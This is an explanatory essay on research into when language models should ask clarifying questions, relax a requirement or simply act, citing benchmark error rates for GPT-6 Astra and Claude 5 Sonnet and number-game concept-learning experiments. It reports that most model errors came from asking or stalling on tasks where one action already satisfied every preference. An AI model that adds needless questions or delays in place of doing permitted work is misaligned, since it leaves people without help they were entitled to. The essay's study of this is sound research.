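A question is useful only if the answer could change what the system does. A robot that must fetch one dax can bring the original, since it satisfies every rule that fits the example. If the robot must fetch a second, different dax, it should ask, because no other object satisfies all those rules. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction when they schedule meetings, choose apartments, allocate objects or match people. The correct response was to act if one action suited every possible preference or objective, to ask if no action did, and to propose changing a requirement if the request was impossible.

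GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.57% of 4,320 tasks. It should have acted in half of the tasks, and it failed to do so in about 14% of those, which accounted for 303 of its 321 errors. Its error rate in the other half was less than 1%. Claude 5 Sonnet showed the same tendency, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks where it should have acted. In a separate set of 540 matched pairs, spelling out in the instructions what each response had to contain raised the share of pairs in which Astra got both decisions right from 76.67% to 98.33%.

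These tasks are easier than learning from one dax because they specify what is uncertain. For example, the tasks with an unknown preference leave only two possible rankings. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has the model generate many interpretations that fit the request, so that its questions depend less on the ones it already rates as likely. But the model still has to generate the right interpretation.

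*Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) examined this problem in the number game. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules, and the system chose which numbers to ask about. In one run, the correct rule was "multiples of 4". After learning that 64 and 32 were members, the system was almost 100% confident in "powers of 2". It asked about 22 and 77, neither of which fits either rule, before 36 revealed the mistake. A learner that stopped asking once its hypotheses agreed would have kept the wrong rule.

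Choosing the questions expected to be most informative helped with some complicated rules. This strategy found "multiples of 3 or 7" in eight questions, while asking only about numbers that fit the current best rule did not find it within the limit of 50. For "powers of 2", however, the first strategy took five attempts and the simpler one took two. Neither found "one less than a prime" within 50 questions. Chari and Pattanaik conclude that good questions can't make up for a language model that almost never proposes the right rule.
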